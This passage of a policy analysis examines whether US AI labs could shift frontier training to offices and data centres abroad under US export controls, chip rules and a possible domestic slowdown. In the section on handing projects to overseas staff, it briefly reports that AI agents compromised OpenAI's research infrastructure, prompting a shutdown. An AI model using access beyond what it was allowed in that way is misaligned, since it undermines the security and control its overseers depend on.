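But the London team would want to use its company's private code. Most of that code comes from San Francisco and stays subject to the EAR in London. It needs no licence for Britain today, but Commerce could send a letter requiring one for the training code and technical know-how behind frontier models. The San Francisco office would then need a licence to send London a code update or a design document, or to explain a new training method on a video call. This would disrupt teams that change the same code every day much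 more than losing one model would. The London staff would still have the knowledge they had already gained. If they passed controlled US know-how to another firm, that would count as a transfer under the EAR, but the government could not take the knowledge back.

Commerce has less power over American citizens who work in London. According to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the Export Control Reform Act lets the president regulate exports and "certain high-risk activities" of US persons. The statute lists activities involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military, security and intelligence services. In October 2022, BIS used its rules on these activities to restrict the help Americans could give advanced Chinese chip factories. Training a commercial model in London for an American company is much further from the listed activities than that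 help was.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government once wrote a standing rule on the export of model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days in office. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that one aim was to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

The rule added entry 4E091 to the BIS list, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California's law. A company would have needed a licence to send these weights almost anywhere, but the rule exempted recipients in 18 allied countries if their ultimate parent was based in the United States or one of those countries. Britain, France, Ireland, Germany and Japan were among the 18, so OpenAI could have kept sending weights to London, Dublin, Paris and Tokyo without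 a licence. Anthropic and Google would generally have needed one to send weights to Zurich, because Switzerland was not among the 18.

The rule also covered closed weights above the threshold that a company trained in another country using advanced chips subject to US controls. Almost every frontier developer outside China depends on such chips. A team in London could not have escaped the rule by training its model in Norway, although the exception for allies would have let it keep the weights there.

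Other provisions limited where companies could put their chips. A US cloud provider that wanted general permission to build AI data centres around the world would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least three-quarters in the United States and the 18 allied countries combined. It could have put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. These limits would have done little to stop a company from running its work from London, because up to half of its computing power could have been in Britain, Norway and other allied countries, which is more than enough for a large training run.

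None of this took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and a senior Commerce official told BIS not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith (2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Commerce promised a replacement but gave no date. The rule remained in the regulations in the meantime. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO later found that the instruction not to enforce it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress.

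BIS formally removed most of the rule, including entry 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS used the same document to introduce the new licence requirement for data centres serving Chinese companies.

Commerce therefore had an unenforced control on weights available in June 2026, but it wrote a letter to Anthropic instead. Enforcing the old rule would have revived a Biden policy that the administration had publicly condemned. The rule also would not have affected Anthropic's London office, because of its exception for allies, and it controlled weights rather than the use of a model over a network. The letter avoided these problems. With the rule gone, a government that wanted to cut off overseas offices would have to send more letters or write a new rule, and a new rule would probably take months.

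### The encryption controls of the 1990s

US technology companies faced a similar problem with encryption in the 1990s. The government treated strong encryption software as a weapon until the end of 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial products to the Commerce Department's export rules. Companies could generally export only weak versions, often limited to a 40-bit key. In January 1997, a graduate student cracked a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university computers. Foreign customers wanted stronger encryption, and foreign competitors were willing to sell it.

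Several American companies therefore had the work done abroad. In May 1997 Sun Microsystems, a California computer maker, announced that it would sell strong encryption software written by Elvis+, a Russian company in which it held a small stake. Elvis+ had worked from Sun's published specifications, but an official investigation into whether Sun's engineers had also helped privately delayed the product. RSA Data Security, whose founders had invented one of the main encryption methods, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999. It hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Brisbane programmers who had already written a popular free encryption library without US help.

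RSA and Sun chose independent developers because of a rule the Commerce Department adopted in December 1996. It barred US persons from giving foreigners technical assistance, including training, intended to help them develop strong encryption abroad. An American company could own the foreign developer and sell its product, but the company's American engineers could not help write it without a licence.

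A frontier lab would find RSA's approach much harder to copy. Young and Hudson could write an encryption library with ordinary computers and published mathematics, but a training team in London needs an enormous cluster and unpublished methods, and it shares both with its head office. To do the same, Anthropic would have to separate its London researchers from San Francisco completely, so that they could not use the head office's models or training code, or ask a colleague there why a run had failed. Google would have even more trouble, since its London staff already work on Gemini with people in California.

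A modern version of the technical-assistance rule would do more damage to an overseas AI office than the original did to RSA, but Commerce would find it harder to adopt. In 1996 the department ran its export rules under emergency powers because the older export statute had lapsed. The 2018 act gives it a permanent basis for export controls but limits its authority over US persons to the listed activities, so a general ban on US persons helping the London office would probably need new legislation or another declared emergency.

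The government eventually let companies share encryption with their own foreign offices. At the end of 1998 it allowed US companies to export strong encryption to most of their foreign subsidiaries for internal use. Rules issued in January 2000 went further, and the exception in today's EAR lets subsidiaries use American encryption software, source code and know-how to develop new products. The exception also covers foreign employees of US companies. Products that a subsidiary develops this way remain subject to US export rules, so the government still controls their sale to outsiders.

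Commerce followed the same logic in June 2026, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees before it let the public use Fable 5 again. If the government's purpose is to keep a dangerous model away from spies and hackers, it can reasonably trust a company's own staff, provided the company vets them and protects its computers. If the purpose were to slow frontier work, an exception for subsidiaries would make no sense, because the parent could send its models and methods to offices that could continue the work. Even without the exception, export controls would leave American employees in California free to continue.

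## Could an overseas office train a frontier model without computers in the United States?

On public evidence, an overseas office could not have trained a new frontier model in 2026 without computers in the United States. The largest data centres that outsiders have linked to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all there. A site in southern Norway could repeat the training of Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, in roughly five to nine months if one company had the whole site to itself. A much larger site in Abu Dhabi may open in December 2026. US chip rules do little to stop an American company from building data centres in Britain, France, Switzerland or Japan, but the US government could change those rules faster than anyone could build a large one.

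### Remote work on American machines

Researchers abroad use the same machines as their head office, so a US law against large training runs in the country would stop their runs too. A ban on new data centres, or a grid pause like the one in Texas, would affect them more slowly and leave the offices competing for a fixed number of chips.

The company could copy its model to a foreign data centre instead. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and a 10-gigabit connection can carry that across the Atlantic in about half an hour. The company would not normally need an export licence to send the model to Britain or Norway. Moving the training data and code would take days rather than months. Finding enough chips abroad would be much harder.

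A company might free some foreign chips for training by moving inference, which means running finished models for customers, to the United States. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025. If a US law restricted training but not inference, OpenAI could serve its European customers from Texas and train on any machines in Europe that had been serving them. OpenAI hasn't said how many such machines it has, and they may be too scattered for one large training run, in which tens of thousands of chips constantly exchange results.

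### Where the companies' computers are

In November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 96 large AI data centres, most of them in the United States. Texas had 14, and Ohio and Virginia had seven each. The five with the most computing power were all American, but the top five by electrical power included one foreign site, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, with 473 megawatts (MW). The five largest planned sites are all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

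The table combines these records with Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each company used at the end of 2025. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Brackets show 90% confidence intervals.

| Company | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | Large US sites linked to it | Compute abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million (1.3–2.2 million) | Abilene, Texas | Possibly a site in Norway; one under construction in Abu Dhabi |
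| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million (1.0–2.5 million) | Papillion, Nebraska | Unknown |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million (0.8–1.7 million) | New Carlisle, Indiana; Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee | Unknown |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million (0.6–1.6 million) | New Albany, Ohio | Unknown |

Some of the unknown amounts could be large. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers about 45% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 78%, and notes that AI companies' deals to rent particular sites are often secret. Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so it should be less likely to miss a large foreign one. But none of the four companies publishes its research computing by country.

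World totals give a rough ceiling on the computing power available outside the United States and China. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known AI clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI, which called the shares of Germany, Japan and France marginal. That leaves about 10% for all other countries combined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put global AI compute at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. If the 10% share still held, those countries would have about 1.7 million, as much as OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. The share and the total come from different datasets and dates, so the true number could be well above or below this.

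American companies also own many of the machines abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave, which owns the chips at the Norwegian site in the table, is also a US company. A US law that covered American companies and the foreign firms they control could stop a training run on those machines, even in Europe. An office would have to rent computers from a foreign company, such as Nscale in Britain or G42 in Abu Dhabi, to avoid such a law.

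### How many chips a frontier run needs

Developers rarely publish the compute behind a model. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4. To find how many chips such a run needs, divide the total by the work one chip does during the run:

*N* = *C* / (*s* × *u* × *t*)

Here *C* is the total number of operations, *s* is the chip's top speed, *u* is the share of that speed it reaches in practice and *t* is the length of the run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Suppose each chip reaches 40% of its top speed and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, and the whole run needs about 145,000 chips.

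They would also need over 200 MW of power. xAI's first Colossus data centre had a capacity of 280 to 300 MW in 2025, according to *From Chips to Grids*, a study by the European think tank interface. Its computing power that year equalled about 200,000 H100s, which works out to roughly 1.5 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, including cooling and networking. At that rate, 145,000 chips need about 217 MW.

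Newer training methods reduce the number of chips needed, and newer chips reduce the power. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 work twice as fast. If the chips still reached 40% of their top speed, about 72,000 would be enough. They usually reach a smaller share of their top speed with 8-bit numbers, so the requirement is probably between 72,000 and 145,000. The recent chips at the Norwegian site provide the equivalent of about 51,000 H100s from 42 MW. At that rate, the equivalent of 145,000 H100s would need about 120 MW.

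But a frontier model developed in 2026 may need far more compute than Grok 4 did. Colossus 2, also in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. In 100 days it could perform nearly 4 × 10²⁷ operations, almost eight times the Grok 4 estimate. Its owner may not devote the whole site to one model. However, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and developers are unlikely to use all of the new capacity to serve customers.

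A company also needs chips for the experiments that come before a final run. OpenAI's research spending in 2024 was about ten times what it spent on final runs. If a developer used compute in the same proportion, developing a Grok 4-sized model would take about 400,000 H100s for a year. This estimate is probably too high, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, but even half that many would be more than any known operating site in Europe could supply.

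### Sites in Europe, Japan and the Gulf

Isambard-AI in Bristol, the British government's most powerful AI computer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. Training Grok 4 on it would take more than seven years. It also serves academic and public research, so an American company could not expect to take it over.

Commercial sites are larger, but most of the big ones are still only planned. The table uses the same assumptions for each site (40% use, and the whole site for one run). For planned sites, the estimates use figures from the Norwegian site, either about 2.5 H100s per chip or the same computing power per megawatt. Using 8-bit numbers could cut training times by up to half.

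| Site | Status | H100 equivalents | Time for a Grok 4-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Running | 5,400 | 7 years |
| CoreWeave, southern Norway | Running | 51,000 | 9 months |
| Mistral, south of Paris | First phase announced for 2026 | about 45,000 | 10 months |
| Stargate UK, all phases | Paused | about 78,000 | 6 months |
| Nscale, Loughton, near London | Delayed | up to 110,000 | 4 months |
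| SoftBank, Sakai, Japan | Announced for 2026 | up to 180,000 | under 3 months |
| Nscale and Aker, near Narvik, Norway | Announced for 2026; OpenAI has pulled back | about 250,000 | 2 months |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Due December 2026 | 253,000 | 2 months |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | Projected for 2028 | 2 million | 1 week |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Running | 1.1 million | 2 weeks |

The southern Norwegian site had about 20,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the copy of Epoch AI's records published by Globaia (2026). Those records list OpenAI as the site's user, but only as speculation. In 100 days the site could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train what California's law would count as a frontier model.

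The French and Japanese figures come from company announcements. In 2025 Mistral planned a first phase of 18,000 Nvidia chips in a 40 MW data centre near Paris. A group that includes Mistral, Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, has proposed a campus at Fouju, also near Paris, that would use up to 1,400 MW and start opening in 2028. SoftBank, a Japanese technology group and large investor in OpenAI, bought part of a former Sharp television-panel factory in Sakai and planned a data centre of about 150 MW there. In the summer of 2025 SoftBank had just over 10,000 Nvidia chips in Japan, too few to train a frontier model.

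Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi is the best prospect outside the United States. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), G42, an Emirati company, probably owns the chips there and OpenAI will use them. The first two buildings would give OpenAI 200 MW, enough to train Grok 4 in about two months. OpenAI's London researchers could run jobs there as they do in Texas. But Epoch AI estimated the opening date from satellite images taken in November 2025, and by that estimate the site still had no working capacity in mid-November 2026. The US government also limits the supply of chips. The reported export agreements suggest that G42 or Oracle can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about as many as the first phase needs.

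The European Union hopes to help pay for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced processors. An earlier policy brief by interface argued that leading AI labs such as OpenAI, xAI and Google were the only customers with enough work to fill them. Operators in Europe might therefore be eager to rent to an American company that could no longer train at home, if the gigafactories existed by then.

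### Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and Nscale in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. OpenAI committed only to "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, a number that might later grow to 31,000, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. The partners named only one location, Cobalt Park in north-east England, which already had about 35 MW of data centres. Nobody had applied for planning permission to expand it or started building.

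On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project and blamed regulation and the cost of energy. It promised to continue "when the right conditions" allowed long-term investment, according to a Reuters report carried by Allwork.Space, *U.K.’s AI Hub Ambitions Hit Roadblock As OpenAI Halts Infrastructure Buildout* (2026). The main regulatory complaint was about copyright. The British government had planned to let AI developers train on protected works, but backed away in March after protests from musicians and other artists.

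Others doubted that this was the full explanation. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI was reducing its risks before a stock-market listing and might also be putting pressure on ministers. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the complaint about regulation "laughable", since the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems, but thought that energy costs could well have deterred the company. He has a point about regulation, because copyright law would not have made Cobalt Park more expensive to run. The law matters mainly to companies that train models in Britain, and much of Stargate UK's purpose was to run finished models for British customers.

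When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, it hadn't leased any of the chips, though it was still talking to Nscale, according to Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI withdrew from its investment in Norway, interface reported. In July the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). OpenAI has not announced a restart.

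Nscale's other large British project, a data centre at Loughton in Essex, has since run into trouble too. Nscale says the site can grow to 90 MW. The company first moved the opening from 2026 to the spring of 2027 because it was waiting for newer chips and full planning approval. By October the main obstacle was the electricity grid, and Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026) put the opening in the next decade. Microsoft, the only customer Nscale had publicly named for the site, then pulled out over the power supply (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). If Microsoft could not get 90 MW near London in time, OpenAI or Anthropic would probably struggle to get 200 MW.

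### How long a large site takes to build

Among the largest American sites, the fastest went from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Reaching a full gigawatt takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction, based on the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. In Abu Dhabi, builders began clearing land in June 2025. The first 200 MW would take 18 months if they open on time, and Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt about a year later.

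Europe is likely to be slower because of its power grids. interface found that new sites there face queues of several years for a connection, and that energy prices have also delayed projects or sent them elsewhere. Developers have therefore looked to the Nordic countries, where electricity is cheaper. Mistral has committed €1.2 billion to a cluster in Sweden. At Epoch AI's average cost, a 200 MW site would take nearly $8 billion, about two-thirds of it for servers and networking.

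A new data centre would be useless in a six-month slowdown because it would not be finished in time. A company that expected several years of restrictions might still start building, or buy out the tenants of an existing site. It could also rent foreign capacity for inference before the restrictions began and switch it to training later. Outsiders might not notice, because contracts for individual sites are often secret.

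### The chip rule of November 2026

US law already treats the chips in most of these sites as American goods, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all leading AI chips, uses US technology. An Nvidia chip shipped from Taiwan to Norway is subject to the EAR even if it never enters the United States. The November 2026 BIS rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule but kept this worldwide reach.

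The first of the new rule's two main parts requires a licence for chips in data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries. The requirement applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The test is where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese because its parent is headquartered in Beijing. OpenAI's London subsidiary counts as American, so a British data centre can rent it any number of chips. But if the same data centre rented more than 750 H100s' worth of compute to ByteDance, its suppliers would need a licence, which could delay the chips meant for OpenAI too.

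The second part covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials fear that middlemen will divert chips to China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries. Shipments are exempt if the final recipient or user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there, according to the National Law Review (2026). For exempt shipments, the exporter only has to send BIS a monthly report on the parties, the chips and their destination.

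An American lab could therefore use a large site in Malaysia more easily than a British or French competitor. It would lose this advantage if it moved its headquarters to London, because the exemption depends on where the parent company is headquartered, not on the nationality of its staff or founders.

For advanced chips that go to an American company's own project, the rules now vary by country as follows:

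- Britain, France, Switzerland, Japan and Norway require no licence.
- Malaysia and the other four countries require none either, as long as the exporter files its reports.
- Saudi Arabia, Qatar and several other Gulf states require a licence, which BIS normally grants.
- The United Arab Emirates has had more favourable terms since July 2026, and BIS presumes approval where it still asks for a licence.
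- China and the other embargoed countries require a licence, which BIS normally refuses.

This list follows A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and the older country list that the new rule restored. It leaves open the countries with the most important research offices. Anthropic could fill a Swiss data centre with Nvidia's best chips and train a model there without telling BIS. The chip rule does not limit the size of the training run or the model's abilities, because it is meant to keep American computing power from Chinese companies.

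### How Washington could tighten the supply

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the group of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, A&O Shearman noted. Adding Britain would have little effect on OpenAI's London office because the exemption for American companies would also apply there. To restrict the office, BIS would have to remove the exemption, either for frontier training or for the added countries.

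A letter would be quicker. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion as a result. BIS could send Nvidia a similar letter about large orders for Britain or Norway, but it would still need a legal ground. Its new power to require licences by letter for data centres covers shipments that might end up serving Chinese companies, and an American lab's training run in Norway would not fit that description well.

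Restrictions on new shipments would not affect chips already abroad, so the CoreWeave site in Norway could go on training models for years with the chips it has. But BIS could regulate those chips too. The November rule's restriction on Chinese customers applies after delivery, so a data centre needs a licence to begin serving them with chips it already owns. BIS could write a similar rule for anyone who uses American chips abroad for a training run above a certain size. This would affect an overseas office much more than a new country list would, and would probably face the same legal challenge as the current rule.

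An office cut off from American chips would have few substitutes. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. BIS has warned since May 2025 that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips anywhere may break US export rules, so an American company would be taking a legal risk to use inferior chips.

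The main obstacle to tighter controls is diplomatic. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after industry and US allies protested. That rule barely affected Britain, France and Japan, so controls aimed at those countries would provoke much stronger protests. Nvidia would also lose sales to European companies that had nothing to do with the slowdown, unless BIS limited the controls to American labs.

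### Google's own chips

Google could move its training abroad with less outside help than the other labs. It designs its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), and runs data centres in Britain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Finland. If US law restricted training only on American soil, Google could send new TPUs to these data centres without waiting for chips from Nvidia or negotiating for space in another company's building. Google Cloud already rents out TPUs in the Netherlands. Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it has in Europe, and most of its data centres there also run Search, YouTube and other services.

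Google has also trained across several sites. Its technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training on groups of 8,960 TPUs, called pods, in multiple data centres. The largest pod of Ironwood, its 2025 chip, has 9,216 chips and is equal to about 21,000 H100s. Seven of these pods would match the 145,000 chips in the Grok 4 example. Google could split them between sites, which might avoid some of the delay in getting 200 MW from a European grid at a single point.

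But Google is still subject to US control even though it designs its own chips. TSMC makes TPUs with American technology, so the US Export Administration Regulations cover them as they cover Nvidia's chips. A limit on Google itself would apply to its European data centres because Google owns them. Regulators would also need to send only one order, since everything belongs to one group.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they depend on other companies but have more choice of whose computers they use. OpenAI can use G42's chips in Abu Dhabi, for instance, and a US order to Microsoft or Oracle would not directly stop G42. Anthropic's software already runs on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so it could use whatever chips a foreign provider had. Meta, like Google, owns large data centres, but it relies mainly on Nvidia for chips.

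### What smaller clusters can do

A few thousand chips are enough for much frontier research. Isambard-AI could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, in three and a half months. In 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months, and the model was competitive with the best American models of the time on many tests. An overseas office with a cluster of that size could test new designs, training methods and data mixtures on small models.

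Better methods can also make up for some of the missing chips. OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several benchmarks, and Stanford HAI credited careful selection and cleaning of its data. Small models usually fall further behind on long or unfamiliar tasks. But OpenAI has made its London researchers responsible for data, and they could make this kind of progress without a large cluster.

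Post-training is well suited to smaller sites. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation is spent on the model attempting tasks, which separate groups of machines can run before sending back the results. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025 on computers around the world. xAI's figures suggest that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. An overseas office with the weights of a strong model could therefore keep improving it at the Norwegian site, provided its parent and US law allowed the office to have those weights.

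Companies can also link distant sites for pretraining. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of a model and the sites combine their changes only occasionally. In their tests, it matched ordinary training while exchanging about 500 times less data. The test models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters, and no company has publicly reported using the method to train a frontier model.

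An office eventually has to test its ideas at full size. Researchers use small experiments to predict how a large model will behave, but some changes that help small models make no difference to large ones, and some faults appear only in runs on tens of thousands of chips. A London team with 5,000 chips could give its head office a better plan for the next model, but it would need a far larger cluster to find out whether the plan worked.

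## Which tasks and staff could a company shift to its offices abroad, and how fast?

A company could give its overseas staff new projects within days. It would need months to add many researchers, and probably two years or more to build an office that could run a whole training programme. The new London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic should have about 940 spare desks between them, but experienced people are much harder to find. The best evidence on how US companies move skilled work abroad comes from limits on work visas, which led them to hire about 0.4 people overseas for each visa they failed to get. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) may let a small office do more, if it has the models and chips to run them.

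The table gives rough estimates for a company that wants to move the work and may lawfully do so.

| Move | Likely time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Give new projects to staff already abroad | Days to weeks | Their number and skills, access to models, security checks |
| Hire locally | A few months for the first recruits, a year or more for a large team | Few qualified people, notice periods, non-competes |
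| Transfer US staff | Several months | Families, visas, team leaders who don't want to move |
| Build a site that can run a whole training programme | Two years or more | Chips, electricity, experienced leaders |

### New projects for people already abroad

OpenAI redirected much of its research computing within a week in August 2026. On 7 August it restricted Astra, its newest model, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The increase offset about 85% of the decline. The post also cites colleagues who said researchers were finding other uses for the chips.

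OpenAI moved this work between models, and its figures don't show whether any of it moved between offices. But they suggest that if a slowdown covered only a company's most capable models, the company would probably first give its California staff other work, which is easier than sending the forbidden project to London.

If the company sent work to London, staff there could start an evaluation or a small data experiment within a day or two, provided they already had the code and permissions. A post-training project would take longer to hand over, because someone would have to explain which earlier runs failed and why. A large pretraining run would be the hardest to take over halfway through, because engineers who have watched a run for weeks learn which faults they can ignore and which will ruin the model, and they rarely write all of this down.

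American staff could explain their work to the London team on video calls, but London is eight hours ahead of San Francisco, so the two offices' normal working days barely overlap. If the slowdown also barred American staff from helping, the London team would have to work from old logs and messages.

Security rules add more delay. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted, even though they already knew the systems. An office that had never worked on the company's most sensitive model would also need new accounts, approved computers and perhaps background checks, which could easily turn a few days into several weeks.

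### Local hiring

OpenAI's British subsidiary doubled its average staff from 55 in 2024 to 110 in 2025, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), a Hungarian report on the subsidiary's accounts. The number of researchers grew much more slowly. The London office opened in mid-2023 and had about 30 researchers in February 2026, an average gain of roughly one a month. OpenAI could probably have hired faster if it had needed London to replace part of its head office, but even three researchers a month would add only 36 in a year.

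*OpenAI to create 200 jobs in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had 120 people in Ireland in October 2026 and planned to add 450. It had allowed a couple of years to fill the first 250 of those jobs. Many of the posts are for engineers who work with customers, privacy engineers, and sales and support staff. Far more people can do these jobs than can train a frontier model, so these plans are a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI could build a research team.

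The labs also compete for the same people. The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London* reports that Dan Hyde, who runs an executive-search firm, said American AI companies were making it harder for London start-ups to hire top talent. If a slowdown sent several labs to London for researchers at once, each would try to recruit from the others. OpenAI might fill a team by hiring from Google DeepMind, but that wouldn't increase the number of people in London who can train a frontier model. Google DeepMind's non-competes would also keep some of those hires from starting for months.

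### Spare desks in London

Anthropic's new London office has room for 800 people and OpenAI's has room for 544. Each company had about 200 staff in the city in spring 2026, so if they all moved into the new offices, Anthropic would have about 600 spare desks and OpenAI about 344, or about 944 in total. OpenAI expects to open its office in 2027, according to ITPro's *The UK has the talent, ambition, and entrepreneurial energy*.

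Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many researchers it has worldwide. If each had 1,000 in the United States, the spare desks would be enough for 60% of Anthropic's and 34% of OpenAI's. If each had 2,000, the shares would be 30% and 17%. Anthropic's spare London desks would not be enough even for the staff it expects to have in New York by the end of 2026.

The companies also plan to give many of the desks to staff who aren't researchers. If researchers remain about 15% of OpenAI's London staff, they will get only about 50 of its 344 spare desks. In a slowdown, OpenAI could reserve all its spare desks for research, but it will have fewer of them as it hires.

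A company could fairly easily solve a shortage of desks. The Next Web reports that AI companies leased 565,000 square feet in London in the first four months of 2026. That space would hold nearly 3,500 people at the density of OpenAI's new office, which allows about 163 square feet per person. A company could also rent furnished offices by the month or ask people to share desks. Anthropic's Zurich staff have to come in only a quarter of the time, so one desk there could serve several researchers.

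### Transfers from the United States

A company could send a few people to London almost immediately. Britain lets employees of a multinational visit without a work visa to train or advise colleagues on an internal project, though not to fill a job there. A team leader from San Francisco could spend a few weeks handing over a project in person.

Permanent moves take longer, even though Britain normally decides a work-visa application from abroad within about three weeks once an employer has agreed to sponsor it. A researcher may have a partner with a job in California, children in school and a house to sell, and may doubt that the slowdown will last long enough to justify moving. British and Irish citizens working in the United States would probably be among the first to go, because they don't need a visa for London.

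Some AI researchers would rather change employers than cities, as Lucas Beyer did in Zurich. An engineer in San Francisco could refuse a transfer and take another job there, such as one on smaller models that the slowdown still allowed.

The company would especially need its team leaders to move. Twenty engineers who moved to London with their manager could be productive soon after arriving, but without her they might spend months agreeing on what to do. Google, for example, would have to bring Koray Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud back from California or promote others in London.

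### A complete training programme

A complete programme needs a very large cluster, which takes well over a year to build, and teams for every stage of the work, from preparing data to testing the finished model. The company could hire and train those teams during construction, so the two delays would overlap.

Elon Musk's xAI launched in July 2023 with about a dozen people and released Grok 4 two years later, which shows how fast a well-funded company can build a frontier AI lab from scratch. An overseas office would have an advantage over xAI if it could use its parent's code and existing models. But xAI found power quickly in Memphis, where it built its first large cluster, and it recruited mainly in the United States, where most people with the right experience already lived. A new programme in London would have neither that quick access to power nor that pool of local recruits.

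### How companies responded to visa limits

Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, studied what US companies did when they couldn't get visas for skilled foreign workers. The H-1B visa lets a company employ such a worker in the United States for three years and can be renewed once. Congress allowed up to 195,000 new H-1B visas a year for private companies in the early 2000s, but the limit fell to 65,000 in 2004. Congress later added 20,000 for people with graduate degrees. Demand has exceeded the limit every year since the cut.

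Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020) combines visa records with confidential government surveys of 2,263 US multinationals, covering 1994 to 2014. The surveys show how many people each company employed in each foreign country. Companies must file a form with the Labor Department before they can request a visa, so Glennon could compare how many workers they wanted with how many they got.

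She first compared companies that relied heavily on H-1B workers in 2001 with companies that did not apply for any. The two groups' foreign employment had followed similar trends before the cut. Afterwards, the heavy users increased their staff abroad by 27% more than the others. The difference appeared in 2005 and grew over time. It came almost entirely from the companies that depended most on H-1B visas, but it remained when she excluded the 50 largest users.

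These companies might have expanded abroad for some other reason, so Glennon also used the visa lotteries of April 2007 and 2008. The government received so many applications in the first days that it chose among them at random. On average, the multinationals in her sample won about half of the visas they applied for, but some did much better than others by luck, so Glennon could compare otherwise similar companies that had missed out on different numbers of workers.

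She found that companies added about 0.42 jobs at their foreign subsidiaries for each H-1B position they could not fill, and she found no sign that they hired more Americans instead. If a company wanted ten foreign workers in the United States but lost five of the visas, it would hire about two people abroad and end up with about seven new employees rather than ten.

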